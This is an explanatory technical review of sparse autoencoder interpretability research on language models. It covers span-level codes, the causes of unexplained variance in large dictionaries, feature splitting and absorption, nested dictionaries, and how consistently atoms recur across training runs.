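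Wang and colleagues ran a test on scientific papers from eight fields that helps to separate the effect of averaging from that of prediction. They measured how many of a paper's nearest neighbours, judged by their codes, came from the same field. The share was 66.7% for BatchTopK, 66.6% for Mean-Chunk, which only averages, and 70.6% for Cross-Chunk, which also predicts the neighbouring chunk. On this measure, averaging alone made almost no difference, and the gain came from prediction.

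Mean-Chunk did best at detecting backtracking, which means revising a plan after an obstacle or new information. Wang and colleagues chose one atom from each dictionary that detected it, then had a language model write new passages that kept the backtracking but avoided telltale words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's atom detected 66% of these passages, and the token dictionaries' atoms detected under 5%. However, the instructions also excluded the words that had activated the token dictionaries' atoms, so the test was designed around those atoms' weakness. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that people searching for reasoning in real text will also want to find passages without such words. On the original passages, which covered five kinds of reasoning, Temporal had the highest detection rate. The gap of more than 60 points is good evidence that the token atoms relied on certain words,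 but it overstates the difference on ordinary text.

### Averaging before or after encoding

Researchers can also describe a passage with an ordinary token dictionary by encoding each token and then combining the codes, as Wang and colleagues did with their token dictionaries in the retrieval test. Averaging the codes can give a different result from averaging the activations before encoding, but only because of the encoder's gate. The rest of the encoder is linear apart from a fixed offset, so without the gate the two results would be the same.

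Suppose each of four tokens contains the same topic atom at strength 1 and a different word atom at strength 3. All the atoms are perpendicular, and a TopK gate keeps only the strongest one. If we encode each token and then average the codes, the gate keeps the word atom every time, so the averaged code has four word atoms at strength 0.75 and no topic atom. If we average the activations before encoding, the topic atom stays at strength 1 and each word atom falls to 0.75, so the gate keeps the topic atom.

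Encoding each token before combining the codes can also produce far more active atoms than encoding the average activation. If 128 atoms are active on each of 128 tokens, the combined code can have up to 16,384 active atoms, while encoding the average gives about 128. Der and colleagues kept only the strongest 128 atoms from each combined code to compare equal numbers of atoms.

Small dictionaries can also be trained on averaged activations. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) describes one for GPT-2 Medium with 256 atoms, 13 of them active. Dictionaries for text embeddings, as in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), also give each text one code, but their input is a vector that an embedding model computes to represent the text.

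Encoding first lets researchers use existing public dictionaries without retraining them. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used Gemma Scope this way to detect toxic text, harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. They added up each atom's coefficients over a text and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. Simple classifiers based on these yes-or-no values did better than classifiers based on word counts or on the last token's activation. They did not include averaged activations as a baseline, so their result doesn't show which order is better.

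Papers combine the codes in different ways. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) averages each atom's coefficients over all tokens, which is the same as dividing their sum by the number of tokens. Taking the maximum instead keeps only each atom's strongest response. *Latent Terms* (2026) recommends the sum for a search engine, probably because many weak responses to a document are useful evidence that the maximum discards. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) keeps both the average and the maximum.

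### What averaging loses

Averaging removes details that distinguish a text from others like it. Der and colleagues gave a language model the atom descriptions for one turn and asked it to pick that turn out of ten. It chose correctly 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged dictionary. With the per-token dictionary, it chose correctly 87.0% of the time using sums and 95.0% using maximums, which bring out rare, specific atoms.

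Averaging also removes information about where in the span something happened. The atom for incorrect puzzle answers applies to the whole turn, so in a longer answer it couldn't show which sentence was wrong. Every position also counts equally, although some hold more information than others. Der and colleagues cite earlier findings that the activation at a full stop summarises the sentence before it, and that models gather information about a person or place at the last token of its name. A typical turn in their data has about 168 tokens, so each such position contributes less than 1% of the average.

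An autoencoder can give a span one code without averaging. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one transformer to read a reasoning step along with everything before it and compress the step into a sparse code. A second transformer reconstructs the step from that code and the earlier text, so the code needs to hold only what the step adds. On grade-school mathematics problems, classifiers using these codes were right about whether a step was correct 78.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for classifiers using combined token codes. On harder problems, the step codes did worse than the token codes, at 82.7% against 86.9%. They were much better for predicting a step's length, with an error of about 2 instead of 26, as one would expect when the second transformer has to reproduce the whole step. Because this autoencoder reconstructs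 text and not activations, it has no fraction of variance explained to compare with the others.

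## Why does some variance stay unexplained in very large dictionaries?

Even a dictionary of a million atoms lacks atoms for many rare features, but these features probably account for only part of the variance it misses. The encoder may also choose poor combinations of atoms. Some signals are present on so many tokens that a sparse code has no room for them, and some features lie on curves or in several dimensions, so no single direction matches them. The rest may be noise. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, adding atoms would capture more rare features but would do little about noise.

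Most of the evidence comes from Gemma Scope. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve to the error of its dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, choosing those with about 60 active atoms. Shi and colleagues give the curve as

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of atoms. On this curve, a dictionary of 16,384 atoms misses 31% of the variance, one of a million atoms misses 22%, and an infinitely large one would still miss 18.6%.

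### Splitting the residual error in two

Engels and colleagues fit a linear map to predict a dictionary's residual error from the original activation. They call the part it predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

A missing feature can produce linear error. Suppose activations are sums of two perpendicular features and the dictionary has an atom only for the first. The error is then the activation's component along the second feature, which a linear map computes exactly. A gate produces nonlinear error. If a JumpReLU atom has a threshold of 0.3, it leaves an error of 0.2 when its feature has strength 0.2 and no error at strength 2. A linear map can't compute this error, because its output would have to be 10 times as large when the input is 10 times as large.

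Engels and colleagues fitted each map on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested it on the rest. The activations came from passages of 1,024 tokens, excluding the first 200 positions, which are easier to reconstruct. The maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, averaged over the entries of the vector. The share was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active atoms.

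The size of the error was easier to predict. A linear function of the activation accounted for 70 to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Missing features would explain this too. Suppose the dictionary lacks two perpendicular features, and when they are present in the activation, the first always has strength 1 and the second strength 2. The error's squared length is then 1, 4 or 5, depending on which are present. Adding the activation's component along the first feature to twice its component along the second gives the same three numbers, and this sum is a linear function of the activation.

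Shrinkage isn't the main explanation for the linear part of the error, although Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If it were, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

### What happened as dictionaries grew

In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a given number of active atoms. Engels and colleagues also found that the tokens a small dictionary reconstructed badly were mostly the same ones a large dictionary reconstructed badly. In other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with dictionary size, but too few dictionaries were available to be sure. Allowing more active atoms reduced the nonlinear error in every layer.

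In layer 20, the two parts of the error were about equal at 16,384 atoms, so each was about 16% of the total variance. If the nonlinear part stays constant across dictionary sizes, we can use the fitted curve to roughly estimate the remaining part at each size.

| Part of the variance | 16,384 atoms | 1 million atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear error | 16% | 16% |
| Linear error that remains at any size | 3% | 3% |
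| Linear error that more atoms would remove | 12% | 3% |
| Total unexplained | 31% | 22% |

By these estimates, making the dictionary 64 times larger removes three quarters of the error that size can remove, and most of the remaining error is nonlinear. The 3% in the second row is the least certain estimate because it is the difference between two extrapolations.

Engels and colleagues model the error as having three sources: features that have no atom in the dictionary, a dense component that no small set of directions can represent, and mistakes that the autoencoder introduces. They suggest that the first two make up most of the linear error and that the mistakes make up most of the nonlinear error.

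They then tested whether the two parts differ by training a new dictionary on each part of the 16,384-atom dictionary's error. The dictionary for the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left 59%. Automated scoring also rated the atoms for the linear error about five percentage points more interpretable. These gaps are small for parts that are supposed to have different origins. A dictionary could still explain 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so that part has some structure of its own. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the rise in prediction loss roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the nonlinear error also affects the language model's predictions.

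### Better encoding and earlier components

Most of the error probably doesn't come from the encoder, because a better search over the same atoms removes little of it. Engels and colleagues kept the atoms fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which adds atoms one at a time and readjusts the coefficients as it goes. With the same number of atoms per input, the unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. They suspect that the search mainly corrected simple faults such as shrinkage.

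This is good evidence that the encoder is not the main cause, with two reservations. Gradient pursuit is greedy, so it can also miss the best combination of atoms. And the atoms were trained together with the original encoder, so a search may gain less from them than from atoms trained for use with that search.

Information from earlier in the network helped more with the nonlinear error. The residual stream at layer 20 is a sum of earlier components, and Engels and colleagues predicted the layer 20 error from dictionary reconstructions of those components. These reconstructions explained 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. The layer 20 reconstruction itself predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is partly circular because computing the nonlinear error involves subtracting that reconstruction.

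### What the split does and does not prove

The split shows that the error is far from random and that one part of it changes with dictionary size much more than the other. The nonlinear part doesn't have to come from nonlinear features, though. A feature that is just a direction can also leave nonlinear error, as a small example shows.

Suppose the network has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which appear one at a time at strength 1. The dictionary has atoms for the first two and can use one atom per input. It reconstructs the first two features exactly. For the third, the closest it can get is 0.8 × (0, 1), which leaves an error of (0.6, 0). A linear map that correctly predicts zero error for the first two features must return zero for every input, so it can't also predict the error for the third. The split would count a missing straight feature as nonlinear error because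 the features overlap.

Engels and colleagues had a similar problem. They first tested the split on a dictionary's reconstructions, which are realistic stand-ins for activations because they are sparse sums of known atoms. They removed some atoms to imitate missing features, then added noise before the dictionary to imitate the dense component and after it to imitate the introduced mistakes. The estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the introduced mistakes. But when they built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, the split showed nonlinear error even without noise. They attribute the failure to random directions being a poor imitation of real ones. If a network's rare features do overlap heavily, however, some of the 16% in the table may be missing features after all.

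Shi and colleagues note that predictable error isn't necessarily interpretable. They also point out that averaging scores over the entries of a vector does not give the share of total error explained, because some entries vary more than others. The common summary that about half of the error is linear is therefore approximate.

### Signals present on most tokens

A sparse code has trouble representing signals that are often present, however large the dictionary is. Suppose activations contain 200 independent signals, each present on half of all tokens, so that an average token has 100 of them. A dictionary with 60 active atoms per token has to leave out about 40, unless it has atoms for particular combinations of signals, and 200 signals have far too many combinations for a dictionary to cover.

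The few atoms that are active very often are hard to interpret, so researchers suspected that training produced them by accident. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the subspace spanned by the dense atoms, those active on more than 10% of tokens, from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary had far fewer dense atoms. Removing a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary atoms did not have this effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense atoms. The dense atoms therefore reflect something in the activations.

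Many dense atoms come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, and most atoms active on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner. A coefficient can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two atoms to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

Sun and colleagues also identified what some of the atoms represent. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant at every token. Others, in the last layers, raise or lower the scores of words with a particular first letter. For about 40% of the dense atoms at layer 25, more than a fifth of the encoder row's length lies along directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. One pair of these atoms instead affects how confident the prediction is. Removing the pair's direction made the predictions less spread out.

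Another group of atoms appears to change meaning with the text. In one passage, a pair of opposite atoms distinguished casino facts from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one atom of such a pair and asked a second model which atom's examples the resulting text resembled. The answer was unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other passages. These atoms could still have a fixed but very abstract meaning, which is hard to rule out.

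This evidence concerns variance that dictionaries already capture. It makes the dense component in Engels and colleagues' model more plausible but doesn't measure how much dense signal remains in the error. It also suggests a drawback to penalizing frequently active atoms during training, as Gemma Scope 2 does. Removing these atoms doesn't remove the signals they represented, so either other atoms must represent those signals or the error grows.

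Noise is the extreme case of a dense signal. A network's input determines its activations, so noise here means variation with no pattern that a sparse code can use. Gao and colleagues proposed noise as one possible reason for the floor in their scaling law and trained dictionaries on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. The error fell as n^(−0.04), where n is the number of atoms, compared with n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension. At those rates, using ten times as many atoms removes 9% of the error on noise and 45% on real activations. Error from a noisy component would therefore persist in very large dictionaries, but the experiment does not show that real activations have such a component.

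### Approximating a circle with straight directions

A circle, like the one in which some models arrange the days of the week, shows why curved features are expensive for a dictionary. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary of m evenly spaced atoms, one of which may be active. If a point is at angle φ from the nearest atom, the best coefficient is cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. No point is further than π/m from an atom, and averaging over that range gives

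error = ½ · [1 − sin(2π/m) / (2π/m)]

The variance of the points is 1, so this is also the fraction of variance unexplained.

| Atoms | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

Doubling the number of atoms cuts the error to about a quarter, but no finite number brings it to zero. If two atoms may be active, however, four are enough for a perfect reconstruction. With atoms pointing right, left, up and down, every point is a combination of two of them. This may be one reason why allowing more active atoms helps so much. The atoms of the 32-atom dictionary would each respond to a small arc of the circle, and nothing about a single atom would reveal that the arcs form a circle. (If a feature takes only seven values, as days of the week do, seven atoms can match them all, so the problem is worse for continuous quantities.)

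Real dictionaries seem to do something similar. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Bhalla and colleagues that used dictionaries of five designs to examine curved features in Llama-3.1 8B. A few atoms would have been enough to span each curve, but the variance explained kept rising as the number of atoms grew well past that. Many atoms responded to a limited range of values. When the values were calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some atoms for the decade and others for the last digit.

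Approximating one curve in two dimensions takes only a few atoms, but curved surfaces with many dimensions need far more. When m points cover a surface of dimension d, the gaps between them narrow only as m^(−1/d). With one active atom, the squared error therefore shrinks as m^(−2/d). For the circle, d is 1, so doubling the number of atoms divides the error by four. For d = 20, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many atoms.

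### Geometry across 68 layers

*The Geometric Wall* tests whether such geometry explains why some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. It evaluates 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Most layers have dictionaries of only two sizes, so the researchers fitted Gao and colleagues' scaling law to each layer without its floor. For a given number of active atoms, the error L then falls as n^(−α), with a separate exponent α for each layer. L is not the FVU, because the researchers divided each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation and left out the highest and lowest 5% of the results.

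They compared α with four measurements of the cloud of activations at each layer:

- Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which one can move locally while staying in the cloud, estimated from distances to the two nearest neighbours.
- Multi-scale curvature is the extra share of variance that falls outside a flat patch when the neighbourhood grows from 30 to 200 activations.
- Tangent variation is how much the flat patches at neighbouring activations differ in direction.
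- Heterogeneity is how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

With 50 active atoms, α was smaller where the cloud was more curved. Curvature alone predicted the α of a left-out layer with an R² of 0.98 in the 2B model and 0.87 in the 9B model. That test is rather easy because neighbouring layers are alike, so the researchers also left out whole blocks of layers and the layers bordering them, and compared predictions from geometry with those from formulas that used only a layer's depth.

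| Predictor | R² in Gemma 2 2B | R² in Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Best formula using depth only | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature together | 0.83 | 0.96 |

A negative R² means the formula did worse than always predicting the average. A formula fitted to the 2B model with curvature as the only predictor also predicted α in the 9B model, with an R² of 0.92, and the reverse gave 0.97.

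Three layers in each model had dictionaries of enough different sizes to fit a floor. In both models, layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors. In the 2B model, α ranged from 0.23 at the flattest of the three layers to 0.12 at the most curved when the formula had no floor. Adding a floor raised α to between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three, so the reducible part of the error shrank at nearly the same rate in each. The total error shrinks more slowly than the reducible part, in proportion to the share that is reducible. Dividing the exponent without a floor by the exponent with one therefore puts that share at about 60% at the flattest layer and 30% at the most curved.

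Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, so *The Geometric Wall* also reports an experiment on 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space. The surfaces had 4 to 16 dimensions, and the researchers varied their curvature independently. They trained TopK dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 atoms, with 32 active. Dimension accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew, and curvature for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the largest dictionaries' error, and dimension for 23%. These figures exclude flat surfaces and those of dimension 6 or less, where 32 active atoms are enough to follow the curve closely. On flat surfaces, the error was below 0.002%.

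This is good evidence that curvature can keep the error high in dictionaries of a practical size. The researchers also argue that, when few atoms are active, curvature leaves an error that no number of atoms can remove. The circle is a counterexample, since its error approaches zero as the atoms get closer together. Shi and colleagues also say that curvature alone does not establish a floor. But the layers with fitted floors have an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 26, where the error can fall so slowly that it looks like a floor over any range of dictionary sizes that anyone could train.

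### Curved features or a long tail of rare ones?

A long tail of rare, perfectly straight features could produce the same slow decline. Suppose the r-th most important feature contributes variance in proportion to r^(−1.1). A dictionary with atoms for the top n features then misses a share that falls as n^(−0.1), so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many atoms, just as for the 20-dimensional surface. The error has no floor in this example either, but a curve fitted to a few dictionary sizes could easily appear to have one. The shape of a scaling curve therefore can't show whether the decline comes from such a surface or from many rare, straight features.

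Dictionaries miss rare features. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries had as many atoms as there were true features. The dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but matched only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent.

The geometric measurements don't rule out a long tail of rare features. The curvature measure rises when a wider neighbourhood includes variation in new directions. This happens on a curved surface, but it also happens when the wider neighbourhood takes in activations with different rare features, even if every feature is straight. The artificial surfaces show that curvature alone can cause high error, but they don't show that it is the cause in Gemma.

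Some large dictionaries may also be undertrained. Gemma Scope's million-atom dictionaries were trained on 16 billion tokens, but *The Geometric Wall* estimates from Gao and colleagues' results that they needed about 60 billion for full training. Undertraining large dictionaries makes any curve of explained variance against dictionary size flatten early. It may also affect the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured, because they used Gemma Scope dictionaries too.

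Still, a long tail of rare features fits some of the results poorly on its own. If missing features caused nearly all of the error, the nonlinear part should have shrunk noticeably as dictionaries grew 64-fold, unless the newly learned features produce only linear error. It did not, but it did shrink when more atoms were active, as expected if it comes from dense signals and from curved features that several atoms can represent together. A mixture of causes is therefore more likely, with rare features explaining most of the error that shrinks with dictionary size and dense or curved structure explaining a good part of the rest.

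A better test would be to train dictionaries of very different sizes to completion on the same activations and examine the atoms that only the larger ones have. If the remainder is a long tail, most of these atoms should respond to things that the smaller dictionaries did not capture. If it comes from curved features, many should more finely divide a range of values that the smaller dictionaries already covered.

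## What happens to individual atoms as a dictionary grows?

A larger dictionary has atoms for features a smaller one missed, but many of its atoms are narrower versions of ones the smaller dictionary already had. Some broad atoms disappear, and others stop responding to part of what they used to cover. A larger dictionary can therefore explain more variance but represent some familiar concepts less well. Researchers disagree about whether this continues in very large dictionaries or mainly happens when too few atoms are active.

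### New atoms and refined ones

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small by moving atoms from one to another. For each atom in a 1,536-atom dictionary, they found the closest atom in a 768-atom dictionary by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The closest match had a similarity of 0.99 for an atom for the word "with", but only 0.35 for an atom for the phrase "make sure".

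They then added each atom to the smaller dictionary on its own and measured how the squared error changed.

| Closest match in the smaller dictionary | Atoms | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding atoms without a close match to the smaller dictionary nearly always reduced the error, so these atoms hold information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Adding atoms with a close match usually increased it, because the smaller dictionary already reconstructed the same component, which was then included twice. Adding all 657 new atoms at once reduced the error by almost 10%. The complete dictionary of 1,536 atoms has an error 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the new atoms alone account for a little over half of the improvement.

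Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by also swapping the atoms that did have close matches. They replaced groups of atoms in the smaller dictionary with the corresponding groups from the larger one. On average, this lowered both the error and the number of active atoms. The refined atoms are therefore useful even though they add little new information, because they describe the same things with fewer active atoms.

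Whether an atom counts as new or refined depends on the threshold. Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for Gemma Scope dictionaries.

Bussmann and Leask also collected only the new atoms from dictionaries of many sizes and retrained the decoder. One such collection of 40,214 atoms had a lower error than an ordinary dictionary of 98,304. But leaving out the refined atoms steeply increases the number of atoms active per token. A collection of 10,485 atoms had 110 active, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288, so the lower error comes partly from using more atoms at once.

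### Splitting and combining

Researchers call it feature splitting when a larger dictionary has several narrow atoms in place of one broad atom. The GPT-2 dictionary of 768 atoms has one atom for days of the week, while the dictionary of 49,152 has separate atoms for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The broad atom's direction is close to the average of the narrow atoms' directions. Bricken and colleagues had seen feature splitting in 2023, when an atom for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary.

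Larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six atoms can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine atoms can have one for every combination and activate only "blue square", which is sparser but leaves the dictionary without an atom for blue alone.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second, smaller dictionary on the directions of a first dictionary's atoms, as if those directions were activations. An atom for Einstein broke down into pieces for scientists, Germany and prominent people, among others. Many of the pieces resembled atoms of smaller dictionaries. They conclude that enlarging a dictionary does not lead to a single list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

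### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Splitting does little harm if the narrow atoms are easy to find. Absorption is worse, because the broad atom still seems to track its feature but fails to activate on some inputs that have it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and traced it to hierarchies of features, in which a child feature is present only if its parent is. For example, "this word starts with S" is a parent of "this word is *short*".

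Suppose the parent's direction is (1, 0) and the child's is (0, 1). Among 100 tokens, five are the word "short", with activation (1, 1), 20 are other words starting with S, with activation (1, 0), and the remaining 75 contain neither feature. One dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), which match the features. Another has (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), so its second atom combines both directions. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every token's activation exactly.

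| Tokens | Active atoms, separate features | Active atoms, absorbed parent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 other words starting with S | 20 | 20 |
| 5 tokens of "short" | 10 | 5 |
| 75 other tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The second dictionary is sparser and just as accurate, provided its encoder keeps the "starts with S" atom inactive on "short". An encoder row of (1, −1) does that, because its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1).

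An L1 penalty leads training towards this solution gradually. On "short", the coefficients add up to 2 in the first dictionary and 1.41 in the second. Chanin and colleagues proved that the penalty falls steadily as the first dictionary changes into the second, while reconstruction stays perfect. (Their proof lets the second atom grow longer than 1, but the penalty also falls steadily if its length is fixed.) A TopK gate has no penalty to reduce, but absorption frees a place among the active atoms, which another atom can fill to reduce the error. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption with a BatchTopK gate.

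They also trained an autoencoder on artificial data with four features, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, it recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rare features appeared only together with the common one, the atom for the common feature failed to activate on exactly the inputs that contained both.

Absorption can also be partial. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's atom still activated when the child was present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. Varying the parent's strength had a similar effect, because a single atom can only represent parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the parent's atom must also be active to correct that ratio.

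### Absorption in language models

In a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 atoms for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one atom appeared to detect words starting with S but did not activate on "short". An atom for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a linear classifier used to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the first atom's similarity. But the "short" atom activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

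Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model used this component. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed one atom at a time. Removing the "short" atom reduced the model's preference for S far more than removing any other atom. When they first deleted the S direction from the "short" atom, removing the atom no longer had a significant effect.

They then looked for absorption across all 26 letters, counting a case when a linear classifier correctly identified a word's first letter, every atom for that letter was inactive, and a single other atom aligned with the classifier had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. They found such cases in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more often in dictionaries with more atoms or fewer active ones. This method probably undercounts absorption, because it excludes partial cases and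 cases where several atoms together absorb the letter.

So a list of features checked against each atom's strongest examples would overstate how well the atoms cover concepts. A reader would see many words starting with S in the examples and couldn't tell that "short" was missing.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss so that absorption has a cost. They chose several sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, where m is the full dictionary, and required the first atoms up to each size to reconstruct the activation without the rest:

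loss = Σᵢ ‖x − x̂(first mᵢ atoms)‖²

(They also include the usual extra term for dead atoms.) In the "short" example, suppose the smallest part of the dictionary contains only the "starts with S" atom. On the activation (1, 1), this part has a squared error of 1 if the atom is active and 2 if it is silent. Absorption would therefore add 5 to the loss over the five tokens of "short", even though the full dictionary reconstructs them perfectly. This penalty discourages absorption only if the parent and child are added at different dictionary sizes. If both belong to the last group of atoms, no part of the loss measures reconstruction with the parent but without the child.

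On artificial data with known hierarchies, the atoms for parent features in a nested dictionary stayed active when child features were present, while those in an ordinary dictionary became inactive. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active atoms, nested dictionaries had much less absorption and less overlap between atoms than ordinary ones. They left slightly more of the variance unexplained, which Bussmann and colleagues consider a minor drawback. Some loss is expected because the early atoms have to serve the small reconstructions as well as the full one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee the same useful atoms in every training run.

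### How many atoms recur between runs

If a dictionary listed a network's actual features, retraining it from a different random start should produce the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training TopK dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They paired the atoms of two dictionaries one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, and did this twice, once using the atoms' directions and once using the encoder rows. An atom counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

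By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 atoms for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their atoms, and two of 131,000 atoms for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more atoms were active, and it rose with longer training. Some of the unshared atoms had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single run misses features that another run finds.

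Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used many more runs to test which atoms recur. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms, 64 of them active at a time. For each atom, they counted how many other runs had an atom within 0.7 of it. The average atom recurred in about 75% of runs. About half recurred in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching rule ignores the encoder, but the model and dictionary size also differ.

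The recurring atoms do most of the work. They were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for the non-recurring ones. Removing non-recurring atoms hardly changed the variance explained, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower frequency. Non-recurring atoms responded more often to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation, and recurring ones more often to phrases and broader meanings. (The very most important atoms can be an exception where massive activations create one dominant direction, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* showed.)

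The type of gate also matters. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for dictionaries of the same size on the same layer.

| Gate | Active atoms | Variance explained | Recur in at least 95% of runs | Recur in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
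| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active atoms. It explained 1.6 percentage points less variance than TopK with the same number active, but far more of its atoms recurred. Among the TopK dictionaries, every increase in variance explained came with fewer recurring atoms. This trade-off is avoidable, since JumpReLU with 93 active atoms explained as much variance as the best TopK dictionary and more of its atoms recurred. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled atoms from several runs, kept the ones most likely to recur and briefly retrained them. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

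The directions spanned by one run's non-recurring atoms also accounted well for those of other runs, which suggests that these atoms are not simply noise. The runs may find the same region of the space but divide it up differently. In artificial data where 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane, the other 80 recurred almost every time and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. GPT-2 is a less clear case because its non-recurring atoms effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, and some overlap between runs is unsurprising in so large a region.

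Recurrence depends on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of recurring atoms fell sharply. But recurring atoms can still be misleading, because absorption follows from the loss and the data and so can produce the same misleading atoms in every run.

### Too few or too many active atoms

When a dictionary is allowed too few active atoms per input, it reconstructs the activations better if its atoms blend features than if they match them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* with 50 perpendicular artificial features, of which an average of 11 were present in each input. A dictionary trained with 11 active atoms recovered the features exactly. One trained with 5 blended features in every atom and had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the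 true features and also limited to 5 active atoms.

Blending two features into one atom can reduce reconstruction error when they often occur together. Suppose feature B has direction (0, 1), and on 80% of its appearances feature A, with direction (1, 0), is also present, both at strength 1. Only one atom may be active. The true atom for B misses A whenever A is present, so its average squared error on inputs containing B is 0.8. The blended atom (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the joint appearances exactly and has an error of 0.5 on the others, which averages 0.1 over all inputs containing B. Unlike absorption, blending doesn't require a strict hierarchy between features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, two features that tended not to occur together were blended with a negative sign, so an atom for French poetry might include a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

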